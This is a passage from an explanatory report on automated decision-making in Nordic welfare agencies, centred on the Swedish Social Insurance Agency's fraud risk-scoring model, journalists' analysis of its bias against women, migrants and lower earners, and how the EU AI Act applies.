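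The think tank Demos Helsinki wrote the report after assessing 11 Nordic authorities and then studying three through interviews and documents. It concludes that automation makes routine work more efficient but also creates new work and costs, and has not produced quick savings. Finland's immigration service has automated decisions since 2016 and now does so for eight types of residence permit. Its staff spend more of their time on complicated cases, quality control and testing.

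Before Nav, Norway's welfare agency, began automating the easier sickness benefit decisions in 2018, one employee could handle more than a hundred cases a day. The number has since fallen below ten. Software now handles the cases that took a minute, so the drop does not mean that staff have become slower. A manager who expected the remaining cases to take as little time as the old average would badly overestimate the savings.

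Three cases, studied largely through interviews, are better evidence of how the work changed than of how much it cost. Still, the finding fits Trelleborg, where the software itself seems to have saved little working time. A language model might save more by handling some of the complicated cases, but those are also the cases in which mistakes are hardest to detect.

### The Social Insurance Agency's fraud model

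Sweden's best-documented example of machine learning in welfare gave risk scores to parents who claimed compensation for staying home with a sick child. The highest scores automatically triggered an investigation, but the system did not decide who was entitled to money. According to Amnesty International, the agency was using such a system by 2013.

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published their findings in November 2024. Lighthouse Reports' *Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes three years of requests for information, nearly all of which the agency refused. The journalists eventually got data from ISF, a supervisory authority that had concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally. The agency had rejected that conclusion.

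The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were a random sample of applicants, so the journalists could compare the two groups.

| Group | How much likelier the model was to select them | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Women | More than 1.5 times | Men |
| People with a foreign background | Nearly 2.5 times | People with a Swedish background |
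| People earning below the median | 2.97 times | People earning above it |
| People without a degree | 3.31 times | People with a degree |

The random sample showed that women made no more mistakes than men. But women who had made no mistakes were more than 1.7 times as likely to face an investigation as men who had made none.

A model can look fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a model selects 100 of 10,000 people in one group and 40 of 10,000 in another, and investigators find mistakes in half of the cases selected from each group. The model is equally precise for both groups, but 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second were investigated without having made a mistake. In the real data, the model was 1.2 times as precise for people with a foreign background as for others. Because fairness measures can disagree, Lighthouse Reports tested six definitions and found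 significant differences under all of them.

Under the agency's own test, a group failed the first step only if its share of those selected was at least double or at most half its share of the random sample, or if the two shares differed by more than 30 percentage points. The journalists calculated that a model could select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass. The 2017 data would have passed the full procedure.

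The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that the model was more accurate than random selection, and that being selected was no disadvantage because a human investigator always made the final decision. But payments could be delayed during an investigation, so the harm could come before the decision, as in KY. A parent could run short of money before anyone had found a mistake.

The analysis is limited because the data were seven years old at publication, the agency never released the model, and the journalists could not examine combinations such as women with a foreign background.

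IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, opened an inquiry in June 2025. The agency under inquiry replied in September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case on 18 November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful, because the processing IMY had meant to examine had ended. Parents the model had wrongly selected over the years therefore got no answer from IMY on that question.

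The agency said it had withdrawn the model to check its compliance with the EU's new AI rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send the agency data on absences. Comparing a parent's claim with the employer's record tests what that parent said, whereas a risk score depends on how other people with similar characteristics behaved.

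A government inquiry has proposed that the agency develop its use of data, and Sweden's human rights institute (Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter) supports this in part. In its *Remissvar över betänkandet Ett datalyft mot fel, fusk och frånvaro*, the institute sees benefits in using data and AI to reduce incorrect payments, but warns of poor transparency and discriminatory results.

### What the EU AI Act covers

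The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements short of a ban for "high-risk" uses. Under Annex III, these include public authorities' use of AI to assess eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. A language model that proposed how much to pay for the father's train tickets would normally count as high-risk, even if a caseworker approved the amount. The Act's exception for narrow or preparatory tasks might cover a program that only sorted his receipts, but it would not cover one that profiled him.

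The Act sets technical, transparency and governance rules for high-risk systems, and public authorities must assess the risks to people's rights before using one. The people overseeing a system must also be able to recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much. This requirement is sensible given the experiments, though awareness alone may not change what people do.

Fixed-rule software probably falls outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce a result, and the preamble excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Trelleborg's program and KY seem to fit that description. The boundary is not entirely clear, since the preamble also counts some systems that draw logical inferences from encoded knowledge, and no court appears to have ruled on benefits software. It is also unclear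 whether the exclusion would cover a program written by a language model, as in the tax experiments, because people alone would not have defined its rules.

So the Act would probably not have applied when KY cut benefits without a decision, though administrative law did. Whether the Act applies also does not depend on how much harm a system has caused. A municipality that replaced a faulty fixed-rule program with a language model would take on duties it did not have with the old program, even if the model were more accurate.

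The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July that year. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that these include systems for access to essential services. Some systems already in use by the new date have a grace period. The Social Insurance Agency withdrew its fraud model about a year before the original date and more than two years before the new one.
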